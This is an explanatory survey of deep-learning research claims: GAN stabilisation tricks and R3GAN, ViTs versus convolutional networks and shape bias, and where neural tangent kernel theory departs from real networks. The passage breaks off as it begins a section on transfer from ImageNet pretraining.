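The claim that Wasserstein training with a gradient penalty needs almost no tuning was *refuted* while GANs were still the leading method. In deeper networks, finding the right penalty strength took a lot of computation. The penalty also worked better with five discriminator updates per generator update, the kind of balancing that Wasserstein training was meant to make unnecessary. The value of batch normalisation in the discriminator proved *conditional*. Researchers had recommended it after a successful convolutional GAN of 2015, but it hurt the deeper networks that Kurach and colleagues tested.

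### Diffusion models take over

In 2021 Prafulla Dhariwal and Alexander Nichol of OpenAI published *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*. On ImageNet pictures of 64 by 64 pixels, their diffusion model had an FID of 2.91, against 4.06 for BigGAN-deep, a leading GAN. It needed 250 passes through its network to make a picture, while a GAN needs one. But a diffusion model is a single network with a single loss and no opponent, so people training one don't have to worry about orbits or about how many updates each side gets. Most people who build image generators no longer needed the tricks.

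Adversarial training found a smaller role inside diffusion systems. Many of these systems first compress each image with a separate network. In the latent diffusion models of 2022, this network was trained partly against a discriminator to keep its reconstructions sharp. Developers also use adversarial losses to reduce the number of sampling steps. A hybrid called DDGAN gets an FID (lower is better) of 3.75 on CIFAR-10 in 4 steps, while an early diffusion model gets 3.21 in 1,000. Stability AI's SDXL Turbo (2023) used an adversarial loss to produce images in as little as one step.

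### A GAN without most of the tricks

Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, asked how many of the tricks a GAN needs. An ordinary discriminator only has to separate real images from generated ones, so the generator can succeed by moving all its images just past a single boundary. Huang and colleagues instead used a loss that Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau had proposed in 2018, which scores each generated image relative to a real one. This in effect puts a boundary near every real image and penalises the generator for ignoring any part of the data. They added both the R1 and R2 gradient penalties, and proved that training converges if it starts near the equilibrium.

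They tested the loss on images made by stacking three handwritten digits, which gives 1,000 possible combinations. With both penalties, the ordinary loss produced 693 of them and the relative loss produced all 1,000. With R1 alone, training diverged early under either loss, and changing the strength of the penalty did not help. This is consistent with the proof by Mescheder and colleagues that R1 is enough, because the proof applies near the equilibrium. Training starts far from it, where a penalty on real images has little effect on how the discriminator treats generated ones.

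Huang and colleagues then took StyleGAN2, a well-known GAN for faces, and removed its special features, including a simpler relative of minibatch discrimination. In short training runs, its FID rose from 7.52 to 12.46. The new loss reduced this only to 11.65, and a modern convolutional architecture lowered it to 7.05, so most of the recovery came from the architecture. They argue that the new loss's stability allowed them to change the architecture, but the stripped network had also trained stably with the ordinary loss and R1.

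The finished model, R3GAN, did well against older GANs and diffusion models. Fully trained, it had an FID of 2.75 on faces, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2. On ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels it scored 2.09 in a single pass, while EDM, a strong diffusion model, scored 2.23 in 79 passes. Its images were slightly less varied than those of many diffusion models, with a recall of 0.59 against about 0.63. Huang and colleagues have not tested it on larger ImageNet images or on generating images from text, where diffusion models are most widely used, so these results do not show that GANs could have kept their lead.

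R3GAN shows that many of the old tricks were unnecessary given a better loss and architecture. The gradient penalties lasted, and so did the explanation for them. R3GAN has also found some use where data is scarce. *Beyond Data Scarcity Optimizing R3GAN for Medical Image Generation from Small Datasets* (2025) applies it to images of embryos, partly on the grounds that it needs no normalisation or weight-initialisation tricks. This is right about normalisation but wrong about initialisation. Because R3GAN has no normalisation layers, Huang and colleagues had to choose its starting weights carefully. They set the last layer of each block to zero and scaled down the others to stop the signals growing out of control as they passed through the network.

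## Do image models need convolution?

Adopting a modern convolutional architecture did more than any other change to restore R3GAN's image quality, although by 2025 transformers had replaced convolutional networks in much of computer vision. Until 2020 nearly all the leading image models were convolutional. The usual explanation was that convolution builds two facts about pictures into the network, so the network does not have to learn them from examples.

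### What convolution assumes

Edges, corners and patches of fur show up in small groups of neighbouring pixels, so each output of a convolutional layer depends only on a small window of the image, often 3 by 3 pixels. Researchers call this locality. A pattern can also appear anywhere in a picture, so the layer uses the same weights at every position.

Both assumptions greatly reduce the number of weights a layer needs. For example, a layer might turn a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into 64 maps of the same size, each showing where one pattern occurs. A dense layer, which connects every input number to every output number, would need about 480 billion weights. With locality alone, each output depends on 27 numbers (nine pixels in three colours), so the layer needs about 87 million weights. If all positions also share their weights, it needs only 64 sets of 27, or 1,728.

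Shared weights also make the layer translation equivariant, meaning that if the cat moves ten pixels to the right, so does the layer's response to it. A dense layer would have to learn this from examples.

Researchers drew two conclusions from this, one strong and one weak. The strong conclusion is that a network needs such built-in assumptions to be any good at vision. Few researchers said so outright, but most worked as if it were true, and even those who tried attention on images usually kept some convolution. The weak conclusion is that the assumptions help when training images are scarce.

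### The vision transformer

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) tested the strong claim by applying an almost unmodified language transformer to images. The vision transformer, or ViT, cuts a 224 by 224 pixel image into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels and treats each patch like a word. Every patch can attend to every other patch from the first layer on. The model adds a learned list of numbers to each patch to mark its position, but at the start of training these numbers carry no information about which patches are neighbours.

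The Google researchers pretrained ViTs of three sizes on three datasets, then fine-tuned them on ImageNet. The largest dataset, JFT-300M, is a private Google collection of labelled images. The table gives accuracy, the percentage of test photographs for which the model's top prediction is correct.

| Pretraining data | ViT with 86 million weights | 307 million | 632 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (1.3 million images) | 77.9 | 76.5 | – |
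| ImageNet-21k (14 million) | 84.0 | 85.2 | 85.1 |
| JFT-300M (303 million) | 84.2 | 87.1 | 88.0 |

When trained only on ImageNet, the larger ViT did worse than the smaller one, and both did worse than convolutional networks. For comparison, Dosovitskiy and colleagues used slightly updated ResNets, a 2015 convolutional design with shortcuts around its layers. When trained on JFT-300M, the ViTs did better than the ResNets. At a higher image resolution, the largest ViT reached 88.55% accuracy, against 87.54% for the best ResNet, and needed about a quarter as much computation as that ResNet to pretrain.

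"An Image is Worth 16x16 Words" compared vision transformers (ViTs) with ResNets, which are convolutional, to find how much training data ViTs needed to do better. Both were trained on random subsets of JFT-300M without extra regularisation. A small ViT did much worse than a ResNet of similar speed when trained on 9 million images, but better when trained on 90 million or more. The paper concluded that "large scale training trumps inductive bias", where inductive bias means the assumptions built into a model before it sees any data.

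The trained ViTs had also learned some of what convolution builds in. Neighbouring patches had similar position numbers, and so did patches in the same row or column. In the lowest layers, some parts of the attention mechanism covered most of the image, while others covered only nearby patches. This short-range attention was weaker in hybrid models that put a ResNet in front of the transformer, which suggests that it did the job of early convolutional layers. The hybrids were slightly better than pure ViTs at small computing budgets, but not at large ones. At roughly 1,600 exaFLOPs (one exaFLOP is a billion billion operations), both scored 87.1%.

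A network with almost no built-in knowledge of images had matched or beaten the best convolutional networks, which refuted the strong claim. Many people also concluded, on much weaker evidence, that convolution was fine for small datasets but transformers were better at large scale.

### How much came from the training recipe?

Two months later, Touvron, Cord and colleagues (2020), in *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention*, trained the smallest of these ViTs on ImageNet alone, changing the training recipe but not the architecture. Their version, DeiT, scored 83.1%, compared with Dosovitskiy and colleagues' 77.9% at the same resolution. Training on 300 million extra images had raised this model's accuracy by about 6 points, and the better recipe recovered about 5 of those points without extra images.

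Most of the recipe came from convolutional networks. It used heavy data augmentation, which alters the training images at random, for example by distorting them, blending two together or blanking out a rectangle. It also used stochastic depth, which randomly skips layers during training. At the lower resolution of 224 by 224, the full recipe scored 81.8%. Replacing the AdamW optimiser with plain stochastic gradient descent cut accuracy to 74.5%, and showing the network only one altered copy of each image per batch, instead of several, cut it to 76.5%. Without stochastic depth the network hardly learned and scored 3.4%, though Touvron and colleagues thought it might have trained successfully with other settings.

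A network can probably learn from augmentation part of what convolution builds in. If it is trained on many crops of the same cat picture, it can learn that the cat's position doesn't matter.

Touvron and colleagues also tried distillation, which trains a student network to reproduce a teacher network's answers. A transformer teacher with 81.8% accuracy produced a student with 81.9%, while a convolutional teacher with only 80.0% accuracy produced a student with 82.7%. The researchers thought the student was probably picking up the convolutional teacher's inductive bias through its answers.

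In *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022) started with an ordinary ResNet-50 and changed it step by step to resemble Swin, a transformer that had brought locality back by restricting attention to small windows. They first changed only the training, adopting the methods used for transformers, with 300 passes through the data instead of 90 and stronger augmentation. This raised accuracy from 76.1% to 78.8%. The small Swin model scored 81.3%, so the new training method alone accounted for just over half the gap.

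The remaining steps changed the architecture without adding attention. Giving each filter a single channel to process and widening the network to compensate added 1 point but required more computation. Removing most of the nonlinear functions added 0.7 points. Enlarging the filters from 3 by 3 to 7 by 7 also added 0.7, and going beyond 7 by 7 added nothing. The finished network, ConvNeXt, scored 82.0%. Researchers had studied each of these changes before, but nobody had combined them all.

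Swin has some of the same assumptions built in as convolution, so beating it is not quite the same as beating a plain transformer. Liu and colleagues therefore also built ConvNeXts with the same overall shape as a ViT. The small, medium and large versions scored 79.7%, 82.0% and 82.6%, while the corresponding ViTs scored 79.8%, 81.8% and 82.6%. With about 1.3 million images and good training for both, the choice between convolution and attention made practically no difference.

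### Convolution at four billion images

It was still unclear whether transformers outperform convolutional networks when both have more data. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023), Smith, Brock and colleagues pointed out that many papers had compared ViTs with old ResNets, and that the strongest ViTs had been trained with far more computation than any convolutional network. Earlier papers had similarly compared new recurrent networks with a poorly tuned LSTM.

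Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested NFNet, a purely convolutional design from about the same time as the first ViTs. They kept its architecture and tuned only simple settings such as the learning rate. They pretrained networks of many sizes on JFT-4B, about 4 billion labelled images, using 400 to 110,000 core hours on Google's TPU-v4 chips. The loss fell along a straight line on logarithmic axes as computation grew, as it does for language transformers. The table compares their best network, after fine-tuning on ImageNet, with published ViTs. The computing figures for the ViTs are estimates.

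| Model | Type | Pretraining (TPU-v4 core hours) | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | Convolutional | 110,000 | 90.3 |
| ViT-g/14 | Transformer | 120,000 | 90.2 |
| SoViT-400m/14 | Transformer | 130,000 | 90.3 |
| ViT-G/14 | Transformer | 280,000 | 90.45 |

The NFNet reached 90.4% with one more change to the fine-tuning. The best NFNet trained without extra data had scored 86.8%, so convolutional networks also gain a lot from large-scale pretraining.

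The comparison is imperfect because the ViTs had pretrained on a 3-billion-image version of the dataset, and NFNets run less efficiently on other chips than on the TPU-v4. All the scores are for one task, classifying photographs, and all the pretraining used labels. Still, the results show no ViT advantage that grows with computation, like the one transformers had over LSTMs. Smith and colleagues saw "no strong evidence" that pretrained ViTs outperform pretrained convolutional networks in a fair comparison.

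There was evidence of this much earlier. According to *CoAtNet* (2021), an NFNet pretrained on JFT-300M scored 89.2%, compared with 88.55% for the original ViT pretrained on the same dataset. CoAtNet, a hybrid of convolution and attention, reached 90.88% after pretraining on 3 billion images. The original result was sound for the ResNets that Dosovitskiy and colleagues tested, but it was a mistake to treat those ResNets as representative of convolutional networks in general.

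### Do convolutional networks see texture instead of shape?

Another well-known claim about convolutional networks is that they recognise objects by texture, while people go by shape. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made 1,280 images in which the two conflict, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They showed the same images to people and to four networks and asked for one of 16 categories. The standard score counts only answers that match one of the two cues:

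```
shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)
```

People scored 95.9%. ResNet-50 scored 22.1%, and the other networks scored between 17.2% and 42.9%.

Convolution's small filters detect local patterns, but a convolutional network can still learn to use shape. Geirhos and colleagues also trained the same ResNet-50 on a version of ImageNet in which they had repainted every photograph in the style of a random painting, so that texture no longer indicated the category. The network's shape bias rose to 81%, and it coped better with most kinds of image distortion. Training on ordinary ImageNet had given the network little need to use shape, because local patterns are often enough to classify those photographs. A network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right category among its first five guesses for 70% of ordinary ImageNet images, but only 10% of the repainted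 ones.

A much larger transformer, ViT-22B, later came close to the human score. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) reports that the model, which has 22 billion weights and learned from 4 billion images, had a shape bias of 87%, the highest recorded in a vision model at the time. ViT-22B differs from the ResNet-50 in architecture, size and training data, so the result does not show which of these mattered.

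Other experiments separate these causes a little. *Scaling Up Your Kernels to 31x31* (2022) reports that a convolutional network with filters of up to 31 by 31 pixels had a higher shape bias than Swin, while a version with 3 by 3 filters scored about the same as an ordinary ResNet. This suggests that shape bias depends on how much of the image a layer can take in at once, whether the layer uses attention or convolution. Larger models don't always have a higher shape bias. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024), one family of transformers that match images with text became more accurate when it grew from 5 to 8 billion weights, but its shape bias fell significantly.

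The test also has problems. For man-made objects, Geirhos and colleagues often used many copies of the object as the "texture", such as a field of bottles, so the texture images also contained the object's shape. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) shows conflict images in which outlines from the texture picture are still visible. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025), Burgert, Stoll and colleagues avoided the forced choice by suppressing shape, texture or colour and measuring how much each network relied on it. They found that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, and that modern training or architectures, including ConvNeXt, reduce this reliance considerably. The results also varied by field, with medical models relying more on colour and satellite-image models more on texture.

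The texture finding is therefore *conditional* on the training images and on how far across the image each layer reaches. If Burgert and colleagues are right, it is also partly *re-explained*. The networks do answer "elephant" when people answer "cat", but possibly because they use small pieces of shape and ignore the whole outline.

### Current models and small datasets

Transformers are now the usual choice for large general-purpose vision models. One practical reason, according to Smith and colleagues, is that a developer can use similar components for images, text and other kinds of data. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) compared Meta's DINOv3 with the ViT versions of two other ready-made image encoders, CLIP and SigLIP.

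Convolution remains in use for smaller models. DINOv3's main network is a 7-billion-weight ViT trained on about 1.7 billion unlabeled images. Meta's researchers then distilled it into smaller ViTs and ConvNeXts, as *DINOv3* (2025) describes. The ConvNeXts have between 29 and 198 million weights and are meant to run on devices, according to *Rethinking Feature Conditioning for Robust Forged Media Detection* (2026). Distilling a transformer into convolutional networks reverses the 2020 approach of Touvron and colleagues, who used a convolutional teacher to improve a transformer.

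Convolution also has a practical advantage on large images, because full attention compares every patch with every other. Doubling an image's width and height quadruples the number of patches, so attention makes sixteen times as many comparisons, while a convolutional layer does only four times as much work.

Researchers also still recommend convolution when data is scarce. *X-Distill* (2026) says convolutional networks remain popular in medical diagnosis and factory quality control because large labelled datasets are often unavailable in these fields. *A Comparative Study of Vision Transformers and CNNs* (2025) and *Grid-Preserving Knowledge Distillation* (2026) also describe ViTs as weaker when trained from scratch on little data, but both cite the 2020 experiments for this, so they add little independent evidence.

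Newer evidence suggests that convolution's assumptions are still useful, since transformers improve when given some of them. *IBiT* (2025) adds learned masks that make attention behave more like convolution, and reports significantly higher accuracy on small datasets. *Grid-Preserving Knowledge Distillation* trains a ViT to match a convolutional teacher's features position by position, using an extra module that is needed only during training. Its results suggest that the useful part of convolution's bias is keeping track of where each feature is, since methods that scramble the positions pass on less of the bias.

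The weak claim therefore still stands, but only under some conditions, and there is no fixed number of images below which it applies. Dosovitskiy and colleagues put the crossover between 9 and 90 million images, yet with better training the two designs performed about equally at 1.3 million. Touvron and colleagues trained a transformer from scratch on the 50,000 small pictures of CIFAR-10. It reached 97.5% accuracy, compared with 98.0% for a convolutional network, although this took up to 7,200 passes through the data.

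Pretraining can make transformers competitive even when labelled data is scarce. In a set of 19 tasks with 1,000 labelled examples each, Dosovitskiy and colleagues' largest pretrained ViT averaged 77.6%, and the best pretrained ResNet 76.3%. A hospital with a thousand scans may do well with a transformer if somebody has already pretrained one on suitable images. The case for convolution is strongest when the hospital must train a network from scratch.

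## Where does neural tangent kernel theory part from real networks?

These comparisons between architectures don't explain why gradient descent works. A deep network's loss has many minima, and it isn't obvious why small downhill steps from random weights should end in a good one. In 2018, neural tangent kernel theory offered an answer by proving that training a sufficiently wide network amounts to kernel regression, an older method that statisticians understand well. The proofs still hold, but most of the networks people use behave differently.

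### The tangent kernel

A kernel is a function that takes two inputs and returns a number that measures how similar they are. Kernel regression uses these similarities to predict the answer for a new input from the answers for the training examples. A person normally picks the kernel in advance, but the neural tangent kernel comes from the network itself.

Suppose a network has a single output f(x), and we take one step of gradient descent on a training example x′ whose correct answer is y′. The loss is ½(f(x′) − y′)². The step changes the weights by −η × (f(x′) − y′) times the gradient of f at x′, which is the list of slopes of the output with respect to every weight. This also changes the output for any other input x, by approximately

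```
change in f(x) ≈ −η × (f(x′) − y′) × K(x, x′)
K(x, x′) = (gradient of f at x) · (gradient of f at x′)
```

The dot is an inner product, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. K is the neural tangent kernel. If the outputs for two cat photographs depend on the weights in much the same way, K is large for that pair, and correcting the network on one largely corrects it on the other.

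The gradients depend on the weights, so K normally changes during training. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) proved that K does not change in the limit of infinitely wide hidden layers.

### Why the weights of a wide network barely move

A network with one hidden layer of m units shows why. Its output is

```
f(x) = (1/√m) × [a1·σ(w1·x) + a2·σ(w2·x) + ... + am·σ(wm·x)]
```

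where each w holds the weights going into one hidden unit and each a is the weight coming out of it. Take m = 10,000, so that 1/√m is 0.01. To keep the arithmetic simple, let every hidden unit respond to x with a 1, and let each a start at +1 or −1 at random. The sum of 10,000 random signs is typically around 100 or −100, so the output starts at around 1 or −1.

Suppose the output is too low by 1. Its slope with respect to each a is 0.01, so one step with a learning rate of 1 adds 0.01 to every a. The sum rises by 100 and the output by 1, which removes the error. Each weight moves by only 1% of its size. These small changes are enough because they all push the output in the same direction, whereas the starting values mostly cancel one another.

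The weights going into the hidden units move by similarly small amounts, so the units respond to inputs almost as they did at the start. K is an average over all 10,000 units, and each unit's share of it has shifted by about 1%, so K hardly changes either. With a million units the weights would move by about 0.1%. At infinite width K is constant, and the network behaves like a model that is linear in its weights:

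```
f(x) ≈ f0(x) + (gradient of f at the starting weights) · (change in weights)
```

Here f0 is the untrained network. Training this model to the end with squared loss gives exactly the answer of kernel regression with K. With a single training example x1, for instance, the result is

```
f(x) = f0(x) + [K(x, x1) / K(x1, x1)] × (y1 − f0(x1))
```

If K(x, x1) is half of K(x1, x1), the prediction for x moves by half the correction that x1 needed.

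### What the theory explained

Jacot and colleagues' proof covers fully connected networks of any depth. At infinite width, the kernel depends on the depth, the activation function and the spread of the starting weights, but no longer on the particular random weights drawn. The loss is convex in the network's outputs, even though it has many minima in the weights. With a constant kernel, gradient descent therefore brings the outputs to the minimum loss, provided the kernel distinguishes between the training examples. Jacot and colleagues proved that it does when the data lies on a sphere.

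This fitted practitioners' earlier observation that networks trained from different random starts usually end up making similar predictions, which Fang, Dong and Zhang (2020) point out in *Mathematical Models of Overparameterized Neural Networks*. A problem with a single valley behaves the same way.

The theory also gives the speed of learning. It splits the error into components, each with its own number λ set by the kernel and the data. After training for time t at learning rate η, each component is multiplied by e^(−ηλt). When ηt is 1, a component with λ = 10 has almost vanished, while one with λ = 0.1 still has about 90% of its original size. Components with large λ are usually broad, simple patterns, so the theory suggested why networks learn simple patterns first and why stopping early can prevent them from fitting noise.

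In *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) compared the linear model with actual training. A network with five hidden layers of 2,048 units, trained on 256 small photographs, followed the predicted path closely, down to individual weights. So did a convolutional network with 1,024 channels per layer, trained on all 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. The researchers suggested that "a surprising number of realistic neural networks" might be in this linear regime, but warned that some layers of modern networks might be far from it and that the linear model's error grew with the size of the dataset.

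The results revived research on kernel regression. If wide networks are kernel machines, decades of existing mathematics apply to them. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reviews this research.

Researchers could check several consequences on networks of ordinary size:

- The kernel should stay nearly constant during training.
- Hidden units should respond to inputs much as they did before training, so the network learns no new features.
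- A trained network should do about as well on test data as kernel regression with its tangent kernel.
- Wide networks should share the advantages of kernel methods, such as fast optimisation, dependable estimates of uncertainty, and less forgetting of old tasks when they learn new ones.

The prediction that a network learns no new features conflicts with the usual picture of deep learning.

### How well do the kernels perform?

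*On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (Arora, 2019) presented the first efficient method for calculating the kernel of an infinitely wide convolutional network exactly. On CIFAR-10, this kernel was 10 percentage points more accurate than earlier kernel methods. The corresponding finite network was still more accurate, even without batch normalisation and similar aids. With a final layer that averages each feature over the whole image, the finite network scored 83.3% and the kernel 77.1%. Without that layer, the scores were 75.6% and 64.1%.

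The kernel describes an infinitely wide network, so too little width cannot explain the shortfall. With this scaling, these networks performed worse at infinite width than at finite width.

Samarin, Roth and Belius (2020), in *On the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel of Standard Finite-Width Convolutional Neural Network*, asked how closely well-known networks follow the theory at their normal width. They trained AlexNet and LeNet, a much smaller network built to read handwritten digits. They also trained the linear version of each, whose features are fixed as the gradients at the random starting weights. They then repeated the comparison with wider networks. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

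| Network | Images | Ordinary network | Linear version |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST (digits) | 99.2 | 93.2 |
| LeNet, 60 times as wide | MNIST (digits) | 99.4 | 98.9 |
| LeNet | CIFAR-10 | 62.5 | 42.3 |
| LeNet, 60 times as wide | CIFAR-10 | 78.8 | 65.6 |
| AlexNet | Ten kinds of snake from ImageNet | 53.8 | 35.2 |
| AlexNet, 4 times as wide | Ten kinds of snake from ImageNet | 57.0 | 39.2 |

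On digits, the linear version of the ordinary LeNet did about as well as logistic regression, which has no hidden layer and works on the raw pixels. Widening the network nearly closed the gap between the linear version and the real network, as the theory implies it should. On photographs, which are harder to classify, a large gap remained even at the greatest width that fit in memory.

Missing feature learning may not explain all of this gap. The linear version of LeNet classified only 42.9% of its CIFAR-10 training images correctly. It has about 60,000 adjustable weights to match 500,000 target numbers, ten for each image, so it could not have fitted them all. The results show that a standard LeNet or AlexNet is far from its linear version, but they are weaker evidence of how a better-fitted kernel would perform. The snake results also come from single runs and 500 test images, though an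 18-point gap is too large to be chance.

Samarin and colleagues also trained LeNet and its linear version from the same starting weights on the same batches of digits. The two networks' outputs diverged immediately at normal width but stayed closer together in wider networks. They noted that the convolutional network that had closely matched its linear version in 2019 had apparently stopped training at slightly under 80% accuracy on the training images, and that a gap in test accuracy between the two seemed to be opening by then.

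### Do wide networks share the advantages of kernel methods?

Even if a kernel predicts less accurately than the network, the theory could still help researchers build better algorithms. Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi (2023), in *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks*, tested this in three areas.

A nearly linear network should suit second-order optimisation methods, which use the curvature of the loss as well as its slope and are very fast on bowl-shaped problems. An existing theorem guarantees fast training with one such method if the network's gradients change little as the weights move. Wenger and colleagues first measured this change. It exceeded the theorem's limit even in networks with one hidden layer of up to 10 million units, trained on only 16 data points. In a practical convolutional network trained on 400 photographs, it exceeded the limit by many orders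 of magnitude, and more data increased the excess. The experiments did not measure training speed, so the method may still be fast on these networks, but the theorem could not explain why.

The second area was uncertainty. In a bandit problem, a program repeatedly chooses among actions, sees only the reward for the one it chose, and has to balance trying uncertain actions against repeating good ones. The NeuralUCB algorithm adds a bonus to each action in proportion to the network's uncertainty, and kernel theory supplies a formula for the size of the bonus. At realistic widths, the formula made the bonus so large that the program did almost nothing but explore. It often did no better than choosing at random, and widening the network from 100 to 1,024 units made no visible difference. The paper that introduced NeuralUCB had used a constant in place of the formula in its experiments. A constant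 of 0.01 worked best here, though nobody could have known that value in advance.

The tangent kernel was still useful in this setting. Wenger and colleagues got nearly optimal results by estimating uncertainty from the trained network's own kernel and fitting the overall scale to the data. The formula that failed assumes the network is close to its infinite-width limit.

The last area was continual learning, where a network learns a series of tasks and tends to forget the earlier ones. Other researchers had reported that wider networks forget less, and had suggested that their weights barely move. Wenger and colleagues found that in a small network trained on rotated digits, greater width did reduce both forgetting and the movement of the weights. Larger convolutional networks forgot less with greater width only if training on each task stopped early. Those networks had not learned the tasks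 very well, so they had less to forget. When each task was trained to high accuracy, extra width did not reduce forgetting, and the weights still moved far from their starting values.

Practical networks are narrower than the theory requires for their depth and amount of training data. Many of the theorems assume a width that grows as a power of the number of training examples. One bound on the width also grows as the sixth power of the depth, so doubling the number of layers multiplies the required width by 64.

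### A different route to infinite width

Width alone does not stop a network from learning features. Lénaïc Chizat and colleagues showed this by multiplying a network's output by a constant. If the constant is large, tiny changes in the weights can correct the output, and the network behaves like its linear version. They called this "lazy training". In their CIFAR-10 results, as listed by Samarin and colleagues, a widened ResNet-18 scored 91.0% with ordinary training and 56.7% when the multiplier made it lazy.

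In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) repeated a small experiment by Chizat that shows the difference. A network with 200 hidden units learns to imitate one with three. With an output multiplier of 0.1, the weights of the 200 units grow and gather around the directions of the three units being imitated. With a multiplier of 30, the loss also falls, but the weights stay almost where they started.

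The same choice exists at infinite width. Suppose the network in the earlier example divides its sum by m, which is 10,000, instead of √m, which is 100. The output then starts at around 0.01 or −0.01. Raising it by 1 requires the sum to rise by 10,000, so each a has to change by 1, as much as its starting size. (The learning rate also has to be larger, since the slopes are smaller.) The weights going into the hidden units also move a long way, so the units come to detect different patterns.

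Several groups had studied this scaling in networks with one hidden layer. In 2021 Greg Yang and Edward Hu extended it to deep networks and worked out how the starting weights and learning rate of each layer should depend on its width. They called this recipe the maximal update parametrisation, or μP. They also proved that, under fairly general conditions, an infinitely wide network whose features change during training cannot be described by a fixed kernel. Lazy training and feature learning are therefore different infinite-width limits of the same architecture, and the scaling determines which one applies.

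μP has a practical use in tuning large models. Trying many learning rates on a very large model is too expensive, so developers would like to find the best one on a small model and reuse it. With ordinary scaling this can fail, because the effect of one training step on the hidden units depends on the width, and a learning rate that suits 1,000 units may be too high for 10,000. μP keeps the effect of a step about the same at every width, so the best learning rate stays about the same too. Researchers call this hyperparameter transfer.

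The recipe covers only width, and making a network deeper raises the same problem. According to Simon and colleagues, there are two reasonable ways to scale depth, and they lead transformers to different solutions. It is not yet clear which is more important.

### Is missing feature learning really the problem?

Most researchers attribute the kernel's weak performance to its fixed features, but Luke Sernau of Google DeepMind disagrees in *Infinite Width Models That Work* (2024). He argues that an infinitely wide network already contains every feature its earlier layers could have learned, so the last layer only has to give the useful ones more weight. He proves that, under some assumptions about the starting weights, any change to the earlier layers can be replaced by a suitable change to the last one.

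Sernau attributes at least part of the gap between the kernel and real networks to the optimiser. The usual kernel corresponds to plain gradient descent, while most modern models train with Adam, an optimiser that smooths successive gradients and adapts its step size. He built a kernel that corresponds to a close relative of Adam and tested it inside a six-layer transformer trained on web text. The standard kernel did worse than an ordinary network with frozen features, and since neither could learn features, something else must have caused the difference. The new kernel performed almost as well as the frozen network across a range of widths.

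This is good evidence that the optimiser matters, but much weaker evidence that feature learning does not, because the new kernel matched a network whose features were also frozen. Sernau expects the kernel and the frozen network to catch up with a normal network at infinite width, but he left that test to future work and calls his experiments "cursory". His proof concerns what an infinite network can represent, and a network of realistic width may not contain the useful features by chance. The proof also does not establish how many examples the last layer needs to find them. Simon and colleagues cite proofs that, for some kinds of problem, networks that learn features need fewer examples than kernel methods do. The optimiser cannot easily explain the LeNet results, since Samarin and colleagues trained both versions with stochastic gradient descent.

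St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025) find in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* that as a network gets wider, the change in each hidden unit vanishes but the combined size of all the changes does not. They conclude that a strict division between lazy and feature-learning networks may be "overly simplistic". Jacot and colleagues made a similar remark in 2018.

The example with 10,000 units shows how both sides can be right. If every unit's response changes by 0.01, the list of changes has a length of √(10,000 × 0.01²) = 1. This length stays the same in wider networks because each unit changes less. But the list of responses has a length of 100, so the layer as a whole has changed by only 1%. Whether that counts as learning features is partly a matter of definition, but it is a much smaller change than μP produces.

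### Where the kernel is still useful

The kernel remains a good approximation when weights move very little, as may be the case in fine-tuning. Simon and colleagues cite recent evidence that language models stay close to their linear versions during fine-tuning. The kernel here comes from the pretrained weights, so its features are ones the model has already learned from a great deal of text, and keeping them fixed does much less harm than keeping random features fixed.

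Theorists also use linear versions of networks to study effects that real networks share. They can calculate the expected test error on a given task and reproduce how error falls as data grows. According to St-Arnaud and colleagues, Jaehoon Lee and others found in 2020 that tangent kernels often outperform finite fully connected networks, though ordinary convolutional networks usually outperform the kernels.

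The theorems of 2018 and 2019 have not been overturned, but the suggestion that many realistic networks behave as they describe turned out to depend on how the output is scaled and on the width being very large compared with the depth and the amount of data. Jacot and colleagues stated the infinite-width condition, so the mistake was mostly that others expected the result to apply too broadly.

Arthur Jacot also co-wrote the 2026 paper with Simon and 12 others, in which they argue that a scientific theory of deep learning is beginning to emerge. They compare solvable cases, such as the linear version of a network, to the hydrogen atom, which is simple enough to calculate exactly and helps physicists know what to look for in larger atoms. They compare infinite width to the infinite number of particles behind the ideal gas law, which still describes real gases well. They think the lazy limit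 is probably the wrong infinite-width limit to study because it leaves out feature learning.

The paper argues for a research programme and concedes that theory still plays little part in everyday deep learning practice. It calls for a mature theory that would reduce the need for tuning, give AI safety work a firmer basis, and have stated limits on where it applies. For networks that do learn features, theorists have so far solved only special cases, each covering part of what happens in training, and nobody has combined them into a single framework.

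## Do better ImageNet models still transfer better?

Most people who need an image classifier have too few labelled pictures to train a large network from scratch. For most of the 2010s, they started from a network already trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million photographs. This is called supervised pretraining because the network learns from human labels. Researchers widely assumed that a network with a higher ImageNet score would be a better starting point for other tasks, which made small gains on ImageNet seem worth a lot of effort.

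### Two ways to measure transfer

Suppose a botanist has 2,000 photographs of flowers from 102 species and a network pretrained on ImageNet. She can use the network in two ways.

One option is to freeze the network. She removes the last layer, which produces the scores for ImageNet's 1,000 categories. The layer before it turns each photograph into a list of perhaps 2,048 numbers, called features. She then trains a logistic regression, which scores each species by multiplying every feature by a weight and adding up the results. The network never changes, so her accuracy depends on how useful its existing features are for telling flower species apart.

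The other way is to fine-tune the whole network, with a new last layer for the 102 species, so that the features can adapt to flowers. This usually gives higher accuracy but takes more computation. To find out what pretraining contributed, she would also have to train the same architecture from random weights.

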